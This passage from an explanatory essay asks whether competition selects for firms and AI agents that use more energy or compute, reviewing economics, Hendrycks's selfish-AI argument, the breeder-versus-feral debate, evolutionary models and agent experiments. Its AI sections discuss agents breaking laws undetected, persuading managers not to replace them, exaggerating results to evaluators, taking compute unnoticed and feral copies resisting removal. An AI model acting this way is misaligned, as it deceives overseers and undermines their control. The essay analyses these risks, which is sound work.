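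Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a general version of these results for economies with complete markets, where people can trade a contract on every possible future event. In these economies, an investor's survival depends only on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are, meaning how much they value future consumption relative to present consumption. Among equally patient investors, those with correct beliefs end up with the wealth.

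Even in a complete market, however, a more patient investor with less accurate beliefs can end up richer by saving more. If an investor who mistakes the coin for a fair one saves 98 percent and a well-informed one saves 95 percent, the first will typically be about three times as rich as the second after 100 tosses.

In incomplete markets, people can't bet on or insure against every event, and investors with correct beliefs may lose out even when they are as patient as everyone else. For example, overoptimistic investors can bid up an asset's price so far that well-informed investors see little reason to save. The well-informed investors sensibly spend more now, and their share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that selection for correct beliefs can also fail when total consumption grows too quickly. Real markets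 are incomplete, so these theorems describe what competition tends to favor but don't predict who will win.

An AI agent usually doesn't own what it earns. The money goes to the company that runs the agent, which may spend it on more copies of that agent, spend it on a different agent, or pay it out as dividends. An agent can therefore be very profitable without multiplying.

### Productivity and profitability among factories

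Economists have often found that productive factories are more likely to survive. But many of their studies measured productivity as revenue per unit of input, which can be high because a factory works efficiently or because it charges high prices.

Imagine two concrete plants that use the same inputs. The more efficient plant makes 100 truckloads and sells them for $90 each, earning $9,000. The other makes only 90 but can charge $110 each, perhaps because it has no competitors nearby, and earns $9,900. Measured by revenue, the less efficient plant looks 10 percent more productive.

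Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand on survival. They used data on prices and physical quantities from American plants that make fairly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Earlier studies had therefore mixed the two effects and underestimated both.

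Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and strong demand each make a plant more likely to survive, and that differences in demand matter more. New plants were about as efficient as old ones, often slightly more so, but faced much weaker demand. Competition thus selects for profitability, which depends on demand as well as efficiency.

This finding counts against the simple claim that markets favor the firms that get the most output from each unit of input. A plant that burns more fuel per truckload can outlast a more efficient rival if it has a better location or more loyal customers. But the study measures inputs as a whole, so it doesn't show whether heavy energy users do better or worse.

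### Energy-hungry and energy-saving firms

Research on energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, comes closer to answering this question. An industry's average energy intensity can fall because firms become more efficient or because the more efficient firms produce a larger share of the output. Suppose two firms each make 100 chairs, one using 2 units of energy per chair and the other using 1, for an average of 1.5. If the more efficient firm expands to 150 chairs and the other shrinks to 50, the average falls to 1.25, although neither firm has changed how it works.

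In *The Survival of the Energy-Fittest*, Jo and Houde (2026) found that firm exits and shifts in market share did more to lower the energy intensity of French manufacturing than improvements inside firms did. A seminar abstract of the study also reports causal evidence that energy prices drive this selection.

This is the most direct market evidence against the idea that competition favors the biggest consumers, because the firms that gained market share used less energy per unit of output. Yet a thrifty firm that expands may use more energy than before. In the chair example, the thrifty firm's consumption rises from 100 units to 150, while the industry's total falls from 300 to 250. If customers also bought 300 chairs instead of 200, at the new market shares, the industry would use 375 units. Competition can therefore reduce energy per chair while total energy use rises.

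If researchers measure energy efficiency by dividing energy use by revenue, a firm that charges high prices will look efficient for the same reason that the expensive concrete plant looked productive.

For most firms, the pressure to save energy is probably weak. *The Many Channels of Firm's Adjustment to Energy Shocks* finds that energy bills were a very small share of French manufacturers' total costs from 1996 to 2019, although firms still responded quickly and strongly when prices jumped. If energy makes up 2 percent of a firm's costs, halving its use saves 1 percent, which a slightly better sales team could easily outweigh. If energy makes up 30 percent, halving it saves 15 percent and could decide whether the firm survives. Energy is generally a larger share of costs in steel, cement and chemicals than in electronics and textiles, according to the International Energy Agency's *Unlocking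 the potential of energy efficiency*.

### When using more energy pays

Taken together, the theory and the data suggest that markets favor net income and its reinvestment. Energy use helps only when it brings in more than it costs. Suppose that three AI agents compete for jobs that pay $10 if the work succeeds and nothing if it fails. They differ only in how much compute they use and how often they succeed:

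| Compute per job | Success rate | Net income at $1 per unit | Net income at $0.10 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 60% | $5.00 | $5.90 |
| 3 units | 90% | $6.00 | $8.70 |
| 9 units | 98% | $0.80 | $8.90 |

When compute costs $1 a unit, the moderate agent earns the most and the heaviest user earns the least. When it costs 10 cents, the heaviest user earns slightly more than the others. This matches the battery example, where maximizing useful power was the best policy only when energy was nearly free. Cheap energy makes high consumption easier to sustain, but even then the last 6 units of compute increase profit only because they raise the success rate.

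High energy consumption can also persist when energy companies and their customers pass some of the costs on to others, for example through air pollution. Suppose each unit of energy in the bicycle example sells for $5 but does $3 of damage to people nearby. The hungry factory still has the cheaper frame at $30, but counting the damage, its frame costs society $36, compared with $34 for the thrifty factory's. Competition would select for the more costly method because the factory doesn't pay for the harm.

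Subsidies can have the same effect. If energy costs $8 a unit and the government pays $3 of it, factories that use more energy will again undercut those that use less. Many governments give exemptions or subsidies to large firms in energy-intensive industries to help them compete abroad, and von Graevenitz, Krug and Rottner warn that this may keep resources from going to the firms that use them best. *Energy and Misallocation* (2018) similarly argues that distortions in Brazilian manufacturing allow unproductive firms to survive, and that wide differences in energy efficiency may partly reflect energy going to the wrong firms.

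Market power also weakens selection. A firm with no close competitors can charge $50 for a frame that costs it $36 to make, so it can survive for years without adopting a method that would lower the cost to $34. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that competition leaves only firms whose policies are close to the best possible, but he limited this claim to firms in active competition, excluding isolated monopolies.

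Outside funding can also keep a firm alive while it loses money. Blume and Easley point out that investors with correct expectations in complete markets would never fund a firm that fails to maximize profit, but investors with mistaken expectations might. The firm's survival then depends on how long those investors keep their own wealth. A company that runs AI agents at a loss could expand for years on such funding, and its growth would reflect what investors expect the agents to earn later.

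## The debate over whether natural selection applies to AI systems

Selection doesn't require genes, and most participants accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions in at least a minimal sense. They disagree about whether selection will shape AI the way it shaped wild animals or the way farmers shaped cattle. The difference matters for energy capture because cattle, unlike wild animals that keep what they catch, depend on a farmer to decide how much they are fed.

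### How AI systems meet the conditions

The "individual" in AI evolution could be a trained model, one running copy of it, the instructions that the copy follows, or the company that runs it. Copies of one model are identical files, so shutting down half of them doesn't change what the rest pass on. They can differ in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before it starts a task. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, made the prompt the only thing agents inherited and let payment rules determine which prompts spread. Combinations of people and AI might also become individuals, but only if they vary, reproduce and pass on their organization, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*

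AI systems can be copied almost too accurately for natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that selection needs copying that is faithful but not perfect, because perfect copies supply no new variants. Cells like ours make at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters per generation. A computer can copy a model with no errors, so new variants come mainly from engineers who change the design, training or prompt on purpose.

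Engineers' priorities affect which variants are available for selection. If engineers spend most of their time making models cheaper to run, most new variants will use less compute for a given task, whatever selection would have favored among random changes.

AI systems can also acquire traits from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when companies freely share improvements, because lines of descent become tangled. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, however, reports concern that AI could evolve very fast, since it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design. Both effects are possible. If one agent wins customers by checking every answer five times, and all its rivals adopt the technique within a month, the technique spreads quickly and total electricity use rises, but the original agent gains no lasting advantage.

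Several groups decide which AI systems to copy. Developers choose which models to release, operators choose how many copies to run, and customers choose which ones to pay for. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone with suitable hardware can also copy the model.

Natural selection may not require copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution if its mix of variants changes because of how they interact with their environment, even if none of them reproduces. An operator could give a successful agent ten times as much compute instead of making ten copies. Boudry and Friederich consider growth without clear reproduction, such as that of empires, a marginal case of natural selection. Either way, the agent's compute use grows as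 much as it would through copying.

### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

In the influential paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans.

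Hendrycks supports the first premise with a hypothetical story about competition. A company uses an agent to write advertisements, finds no mistakes for a year and stops checking its work. Later, companies give their agents bank accounts and authority to hire and fire people. Companies that refuse to delegate lose to rivals that do, and companies with weaker agents copy the stronger designs. Many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so selection could change AI far faster than it changes animals.

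To support the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. He expects the second agent to generally do better because it has more options. Whether it does depends on how well the law is enforced. Suppose a violation earns $2,000 if undetected and costs $100,000 if detected. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the average gain is $980. With a 5 percent chance, the average loss is $3,100. Even then, the second agent would have an advantage if it could tell safe occasions from risky ones, so enforcement would also have to be hard to predict to remove that advantage.

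Animals often cooperate with relatives or with partners that return favors. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would make advanced AIs cooperate with humans. Returning favors, for example, gives an AI a reason to help people only while they offer something it can't get more easily elsewhere. He also expects less altruistic agents to outcompete altruistic ones, so a few careful developers would not be enough. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) says that natural selection makes some misalignment between what AIs do and what people want from them inevitable.

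Boudry and Friederich read Hendrycks as predicting that AIs will have drives to preserve themselves, dominate others and accumulate resources. But gaining control over people may not require much energy. An agent might use only a few thousand tokens to persuade a manager not to replace it. Hendrycks's argument therefore gives a reason to expect agents that secure whatever keeps them running, but it doesn't show that they will use more compute than their rivals.

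### Domestication as an alternative

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is enough to predict selfishness. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that places evolving populations on several scales, including how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case of natural selection because they multiply without mutating. AI development is far from the typical case, mainly because engineers can predict some of the effects of their changes and may replace a whole design at once.

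Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. According to a simple version of this argument published by Human Progress, most dog breeds are now friendly because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. AI buyers may likewise prefer obedient systems, in which case fierce competition among sellers would favor obedience. Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies. Even an airline that competes ruthlessly for passengers gains nothing by flying planes that crash.

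This is a good reply to the argument that selection leads to selfishness, but it doesn't rule out high resource use. A farmer who always breeds from the cows that give the most milk may end up with a herd that eats more, since making milk takes feed, though the cows can remain docile. Similarly, customers could select for obedient AI agents that use enormous amounts of electricity if the extra work is worth more than the extra electricity costs. Customers who care more about the electricity bill would select for agents that use less.

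Boudry and Friederich also agree with part of Hendrycks's warning. If superintelligent AIs escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own, which they call "going feral", selection could favor those best at surviving and eliminating competitors.

### The exchange over evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up this possibility in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think AI development is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replied in a letter to the journal titled *Domesticated, not feral*, and gave a longer version of his case in the essay *Are the Brooms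 Multiplying Yet?*

One disagreement is about whether breeding requires centralized control. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, the many people selecting among versions resemble an ecology more than a farm. Boudry responds that thousands of independent farmers bred medieval crops, so breeding can be decentralized. He adds that people with different preferences would push AI in different directions, making one selfish type less likely to emerge everywhere. This is plausible for traits on which preferences differ, but nearly all users might want agents that finish difficult jobs. If extra compute helps with that, decentralized breeders could all select for agents that use more of it.

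The two sides also disagree about whether intelligence makes AI harder to control. Breeders usually selected animals for traits such as fur color or the taste of milk, which had little effect on how easy the animals were to control. Müller and colleagues expect people to breed AI for cognitive capacity, which could close the gap in intelligence that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry points to chess programs, which have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are fairly weak evidence about AI agents, because they can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to send messages, spend money and run other programs.

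*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders have to judge complex systems by their outward behavior, which makes rare disasters hard to detect. For example, if an agent fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failure. The paper also cites reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization. Because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society, it calls for regulation before the evidence is conclusive.

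In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that such precaution can do more harm than good if it ignores the benefits people would give up. He also argues that apparent deception by a language model isn't like deception in nature. A moth with misleading wing patterns leaves more offspring if it fools predators, but in his view, whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

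This seems too strong. If customers renew the agents that report the most success, and developers train new ones on similar behavior, agents that exaggerate their results could spread. Boudry's better argument is that AI companies try to detect deception and train it out of later versions. Selection would favor deception only if it escaped detection often enough to outweigh these efforts.

Both sides think feral AI, which reproduces without supervision, is dangerous. Trying to remove it could leave mostly the copies that are hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. For example, there might be a million copies, 100 of them resistant. If each cleanup deletes 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, the first leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 resistant ones, and the second leaves about 1 ordinary copy and 25 resistant ones. Boudry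 doubts that feral AI would end the world because he expects defenders to keep adapting, as they have with computer viruses. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

The disagreement is thus largely about how close the present situation is to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. They would assess the whole system around a model, not only the model.

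Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues consider AI less likely to outcompete humans for resources as long as people control it the way breeders do. In an ecosystem scenario, programs could compete directly for memory and processing time, which is much closer to the contest Lotka described.

Ramsey and Tao argued in 2026 that selfishness is not the source of the danger. Evolved traits could cause harm without it. For example, if every customer prefers agents that check each answer fifty times, those agents could spread until they strain the electricity supply, even though each one does what its customer wants.

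### A model in which humans allocate the compute

The first of two mathematical models from 2026 deals with AIs that design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the theorem, without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises to 2.5.

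Fisher's result doesn't carry over to self-designing AI, because a program may produce successors that differ greatly from itself. Harris therefore represents possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program designs successors with certain probabilities, and humans decide how much compute to allocate to its descendants. That amount is the program's fitness. The population changes according to

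yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that it designs program n. The sum runs over all possible parents m.

In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise. If each program designs one slightly less fit successor, average fitness could fall toward zero. A program's long-run success depends on its descendants' fitness as well as its own. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, B's line has grown by a factor of 1,024, while A's has tripled.

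Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper bound, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself.

Suppose, for example, that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10 percent. A line of locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiplies by more than 1.9 each generation. Other programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Those with higher fitness send at least 10 percent of their offspring into locked lines that also have fitness above 1.9, which leaves at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 other offspring per program. The best locked lines therefore take over. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close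 to 2.

AI systems are easy to copy exactly, so the second condition is plausible. But a locked copy must also keep receiving the same amount of compute, and customers often stop paying for a model when a better one appears. If fitness has no upper bound, the theorem fails, and a substantial share of the population can remain at very low fitness.

High fitness also doesn't guarantee that the programs are useful to people. Harris shows that if their expected usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and stays within fixed limits, it converges to its value at the highest fitness, which could be good or bad. This result may not hold if a single program can do unlimited harm.

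Harris also finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness that comes from real ability, selection will favor both deception and ability. For example, suppose evaluators allocate compute according to a score, and exaggeration can add up to 3 points. A program with 8 points of real ability and 3 of exaggeration will receive more compute than an honest program with 10. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment.

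Fitness in this model is the compute that humans allocate to a program's descendants, so by definition selection favors lines that receive more compute. Whether it favors programs that use more compute depends on why humans allocate it. If they reward correct answers regardless of cost, selection may favor programs that use a lot of compute on each question. If they reward correct answers per dollar, it may favor programs that use less. The model doesn't separately measure how much compute a program uses to do its work, so we can't use it to predict whether selection will favor high or low use per agent.

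### A model in which compute is the individual

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine when selection would produce this result. They define an AI individual, or instance, as the fixed amount of compute needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. A lineage is a set of instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment.

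An "aligned" instance uses a share c of its resources to help humans, while a "self-directed" one uses everything to make more instances, so the self-directed instance multiplies faster in most cycles. But with probability p, a shock such as a hardware failure hits the whole lineage at once. Humans then restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage may also be able to restore some instances itself.

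A lineage's growth compounds over many cycles, as investors' wealth does, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth outgrows the others in the long run. Suppose shocks occur in 2 percent of cycles, aligned instances use 10 percent of their resources to help humans, and humans restore only aligned instances after a shock. A fully self-directed lineage grows by 1.5 times in a normal cycle but disappears at the first shock. If a fifth of a lineage's instances are aligned, it grows by 1.47 times in a normal cycle and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a shock. The self-directed lineage has slightly more offspring on average, but it has a 64 percent chance of disappearing within 50 cycles.

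When humans provide only restoration, the share of aligned instances that selection favors is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here A is the lineage's own capacity to restore an instance, and H is the human capacity. Selection favors no alignment at all if humans restore both kinds equally often. With the figures above for shocks and costs, the formula gives:

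| Chance that humans restore an aligned instance (s) | Lineage's own capacity relative to humans' (A/H) | Aligned share that selection favors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |

Humans can also reward aligned instances in normal cycles. If the extra reward makes up for the resources an instance uses to help, selection favors full alignment. If helping takes 10 percent of an instance's normal resources and humans target rewards with 90 percent accuracy, the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of those resources. Payment for useful work is probably more like this reward than like repair after a failure. If so, the model is fairly encouraging as long as AI lineages get most of their compute from paying customers who can tell good work from bad.

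However, AI systems could come to depend less on humans. If putting resources into self-repair protects them more than helping humans does, selection replaces alignment with self-repair. If AI can keep growing without human help, a fixed human capacity for repair is spread over more and more instances until alignment disappears. People may also stop targeting their help, because evaluating AI takes effort and others share the benefits.

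Some alignment may not be enough for humans to survive. In one set of 1,000 simulations, only 52 percent reached the level of alignment needed for lasting human population growth within ten human generations. Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the human population to zero if it can't restore itself at all, because a shrinking human population would leave the AI less able to recover from shocks. These results assume that self-directed AI harms human population growth, so they aren't evidence that it does.

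Under Lo and Zhao's definition of an individual, each instance is one unit of compute, so a lineage with more instances necessarily has more compute. This makes a lineage's fitness equal to the compute it captures. It is therefore true by definition that selection favors the lineages whose compute grows fastest, just as Van Valen's claim about energy was true because he equated fitness with energy.

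The definition also fixes intake per agent at one unit, so the model can't show whether selection favors deployed agents that use more compute. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each need 4 units, then finds a way to do the same work with 2 units each. Under the definition, its lineage shrinks from 4,000 instances to 2,000 unless the company spends the savings on more compute, even though it has lost no customers and its profits have probably risen.

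Over many cycles in the model, a lineage that puts everything into immediate compute growth can lose to one that accepts slower growth in exchange for protection from shocks. Selection in the model thus doesn't favor capturing as much compute as possible in each cycle.

Neither model makes lineages compete for a limited total supply of compute, so neither can show whether a frugal type would win by surviving on less compute than its rivals need.

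### Who pays for the copies

Whether selection among AI agents resembles the breeding of livestock or natural selection in the wild depends largely on who pays for their compute. As long as people pay, they can stop running an agent that costs more than it brings in, so selection favors net income, as it does among firms. An agent might deceive its owner into keeping it running, but it would still need the owner's money.

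An agent that could keep its earnings and buy its own compute would be closer to Hendrycks's scenario, because it could spread without an owner's approval. But selection still wouldn't necessarily favor agents that each use more resources. Suppose a heavy agent costs $100 a month to run and earns $120, while a light one costs $40 and earns $60. If each type starts with $10,000 worth of compute a month and reinvests everything, the heavy type grows by 20 percent a month and the light type by 50 percent. After six months, the heavy type runs about $30,000 worth of compute a month and the light type about $114,000, as long as there is enough work for both. The light type then uses far more compute in total, though each light agent uses less than half as much as a heavy one.

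Agents that took compute without paying for it would have no direct expense from using more, so selection could favor heavy use if it helped them make more copies. But a program is easier to notice when it slows down a computer or raises the owner's electricity bill. The most successful of these agents might therefore take only a little from each of many machines.

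## Experiments with evolving programs and language-model agents

The two mathematical models of AI evolution equate fitness with compute, so they can't show whether selection favors agents that use more of it. Experiments with programs can test this, because researchers can record exactly how much processing each program uses, let the programs multiply with small changes, and see which ones take over the population.

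### Programs that compete for processor time

The biologist Thomas Ray built an early system of this kind, Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). In this simulated computer, short programs copied themselves into free memory, and random errors produced new variants. Ray treated processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of living space. Once memory was about 80 percent full, the system began to delete programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. The ancestor of all the programs was 80 instructions long and executed about 813 instructions to copy itself, or roughly ten for each instruction copied. If every program gets an equal slice of processor time, one that is half as long needs about half as many slices to reproduce, and shorter programs spread under this rule. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced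 almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger.

The short programs won without each taking in more energy. When programs are half as long, about twice as many fit into memory, so each gets about half as much processor time and the population as a whole uses as much as before.

Ray reversed this result by making each program's slice of processor time proportional to its length raised to some power. With a power of 1.5, a program that is twice as long gets 2.8 times as much processor time but needs only about twice as much to copy itself, so it reproduces about 40 percent faster. When the rule favored large programs, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. Selection then favored programs that each took in more processor time.

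Some programs also evolved ways to take processor time from others. Parasites 45 instructions long had lost their copying code, so they ran a neighbor's. This did the neighbor no direct harm. Later, "hyper-parasites" appeared whose copying code didn't return control to a parasite that ran it. The parasite's processor then kept making copies of the hyper-parasite, and the parasites died out.

Capturing energy from rivals thus succeeded in Tierra only while there were parasites to exploit. The next programs to dominate were 24 percent shorter than the ancestor and could reproduce only next to similar programs, with which they passed control back and forth. Cheaters 27 instructions long then invaded by placing themselves between two such neighbors and seizing control as it passed. None of this increased the system's total energy flow, because the real computer ran at the same speed whichever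 programs dominated.

Core War, an older game in which programs fight inside one simulated computer, rewards control over rivals more directly. A program wins by crashing its opponents until it is the last one running. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to be able to evolve, but *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve them, training each new program against all the earlier ones. Separate runs produced programs that behaved in similar ways and did well against a wide range of opponents. The game selects for disabling rivals, which may take only a few well-placed instructions, so these results provide little evidence about whether selection favors heavy use of processor time.

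### Four energy strategies in one simulation

*An Evolution Based on Various Energy Strategies* (Gusev and Martyushev, 2021) directly compared several versions of the energy principle in a simulation. Four agents started in a medium with a fixed stock of food. Each had an intake rate and an efficiency, and split in two once it had stored enough energy. The four lineages differed in how they chose these two traits for their offspring. Three lineages chose from 100 random variations on the parent. One took those with the highest intake, one took those with the highest useful energy, and one took those that wasted the most energy as heat. The fourth lineage took variations at random.

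The best strategy depended on how efficient the agents were at the start. Choosing for useful energy did best when they started out inefficient, choosing for intake when they were middling, and choosing for waste when they were efficient. But when food was hard to extract and offspring varied a lot, the most successful strategy was usually the one whose agents had dissipated the most energy in total. Total intake and useful energy didn't match success in this way. Gusev and Martyushev concluded that competition favors the greatest dissipation, whichever strategy produces it.

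Gusev and Martyushev's measure of success makes this conclusion doubtful. It is the average of two scores, one for the number of agents and one for how varied their traits are. If one strategy ended with 1,000 agents and a fifth of the highest variety, and another with 500 agents and the highest variety, the first would score 0.6 and the second 0.75. Gusev and Martyushev reason that a varied population is more likely to survive a change in its surroundings. That is plausible, but the only such change in their simulation is that the food runs out. They also report that variety was the main factor in success when agents started with medium or high efficiency.

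The model also gives agents no direct benefit from eating faster. An agent with intake m and efficiency η stores energy at a rate of

mL(η − c)

where L is the energy in a unit of food and c is the share of that energy spent on extracting it, which rises as food becomes scarce. The agent divides when it has stored 2mL. Dividing one expression by the other gives a time of 2/(η − c), from which m has disappeared. With c at 0.1, an agent that is 30 percent efficient takes 10 steps to divide and one that is 60 percent efficient takes 4, however much either of them eats. The efficient agent can also keep going until only a sixth of the food is left, while the other has to stop at a third. It therefore has something like a lower R*.

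The simulation does illustrate that maximizing each agent's intake may not maximize the population's total intake. In one setting with large variation, the lineage that chose the highest intake for each offspring usually didn't consume the most food in total. The lineage that chose the highest useful energy did, presumably because its agents multiplied faster.

### Paying for accuracy or charging for tokens

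In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues reported an experiment with language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. Under the accuracy rule, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer, and tokens were free. Under the token rule, each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit, and there was no fine for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The agents weren't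 told the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't adjust their behavior to earn more.

In a third condition, without selection, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. Ten runs of each condition gave these averages:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with surviving descendants, out of 20 |
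|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rule | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Token rule | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Charging agents for tokens cut their token use almost in half but made them nearly useless, because agents that wrote less got fewer problems right and the rule rewarded wrong answers as much as right ones. The prompts that spread under this rule were instructions to be "a silent calculator" or not to write a single word, while those that spread under the accuracy rule were instructions to work step by step and check calculations. Selection was also stronger under the token rule, with about two bankruptcies a round against 0.74 under the accuracy rule. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

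In the last round, the average agent under the token rule still spent more than it earned (160 versus 100), so selection would probably have shortened answers further if the experiment had continued.

The experiment doesn't establish that the accuracy rule selected for heavier token use. Token use also rose without selection, and the final difference, between 443 and 383, was small enough that chance could explain it. Token use probably rose without selection because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. If so, agents could come to use more compute simply because of how their developers produce new variants. Accuracy reached 94 percent with selection and 67 percent without it, a larger difference than chance would easily explain.

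Most real buyers care about both mistakes and costs, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest combining the two in a later experiment. Their averages give a rough idea of the likely result. Suppose a market pays agents 100 per answer, fines them 500 for each wrong one and charges c per token. The careful agents, which were 94 percent accurate and used 443 tokens, would earn 70 − 443c per round. The terse ones, which were 10 percent accurate and used 160 tokens, would earn −350 − 160c. The careful agents would do better as long as a token costs less than about 1.5, but they would profit only below about 0.16. Above 0.16, selection would probably favor some intermediate type, if one can cover its costs.

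The number of agents stayed at 20, so the population's total use of resources could change only if use per agent changed. Under the token rule, the total fell from about 6,200 tokens a round to 3,200.

### Language models that train their own offspring

In the arithmetic market, the experimenters copied the agents. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had very small language models do more of the copying themselves. Each model learns to write out its genome, a computer program, when it receives a fixed cue. The program builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program. When a model makes a mistake in writing the genome, its offspring inherit the mistake, so these errors serve as mutations.

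Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor ancestor, which copied its genome exactly only about 5.5 percent of the time. In each generation, every model received the same compute budget B, spent C of it on its own training, and paid R for each offspring. The number of offspring was therefore

(B − C)/R

rounded down to a whole number. The budget was 40 TFLOP, or 40 trillion arithmetic operations, and each offspring cost 1 TFLOP. The ancestor used 15.6 TFLOP for its own training and so had 24 offspring. Hintze pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 of them at random for the next generation. Those that didn't work took up a place but left no descendants.

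After 16 generations, models copied themselves exactly 92 percent of the time. Two mutations were responsible, and every working model in the last generation carried both:

| Model | Compute for its own training (TFLOP) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After a mutation that widened the model | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After a further mutation that sped up its learning | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

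The mutation that widened the model increased the compute needed to train it by 19 percent and left it with fewer offspring, but the mutation spread because many more of those offspring worked. Selection therefore favored using more compute for training in this case. Total compute use hardly changed, since each of the three models used between 39 and 40 TFLOP on training and offspring together, but the widened model produced more working offspring from about the same total.

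In another experiment, Hintze selected for viable copies per unit of compute in a single line of descent. At each step, two offspring competed and the better one continued the line. The compute needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 TFLOP to 0.0026 TFLOP. The models lost their attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate one piece of text to another, because they didn't need it to recite a genome. The genome also carried a short story that had no function. The story lost about 40 percent of its length, so later copies took less compute.

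The same kind of selection didn't reduce compute use in a line whose genome carried 100 facts, because no useful mutation appeared. Selection can act only on variants that appear, as Lotka and Alchian both recognized. In a third line, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks. An early mutation doubled the compute used by most copies, from 11.5 to 23.1 TFLOP, and it persisted because compute use didn't affect success. Compute use can therefore rise simply because nobody is selecting against it.

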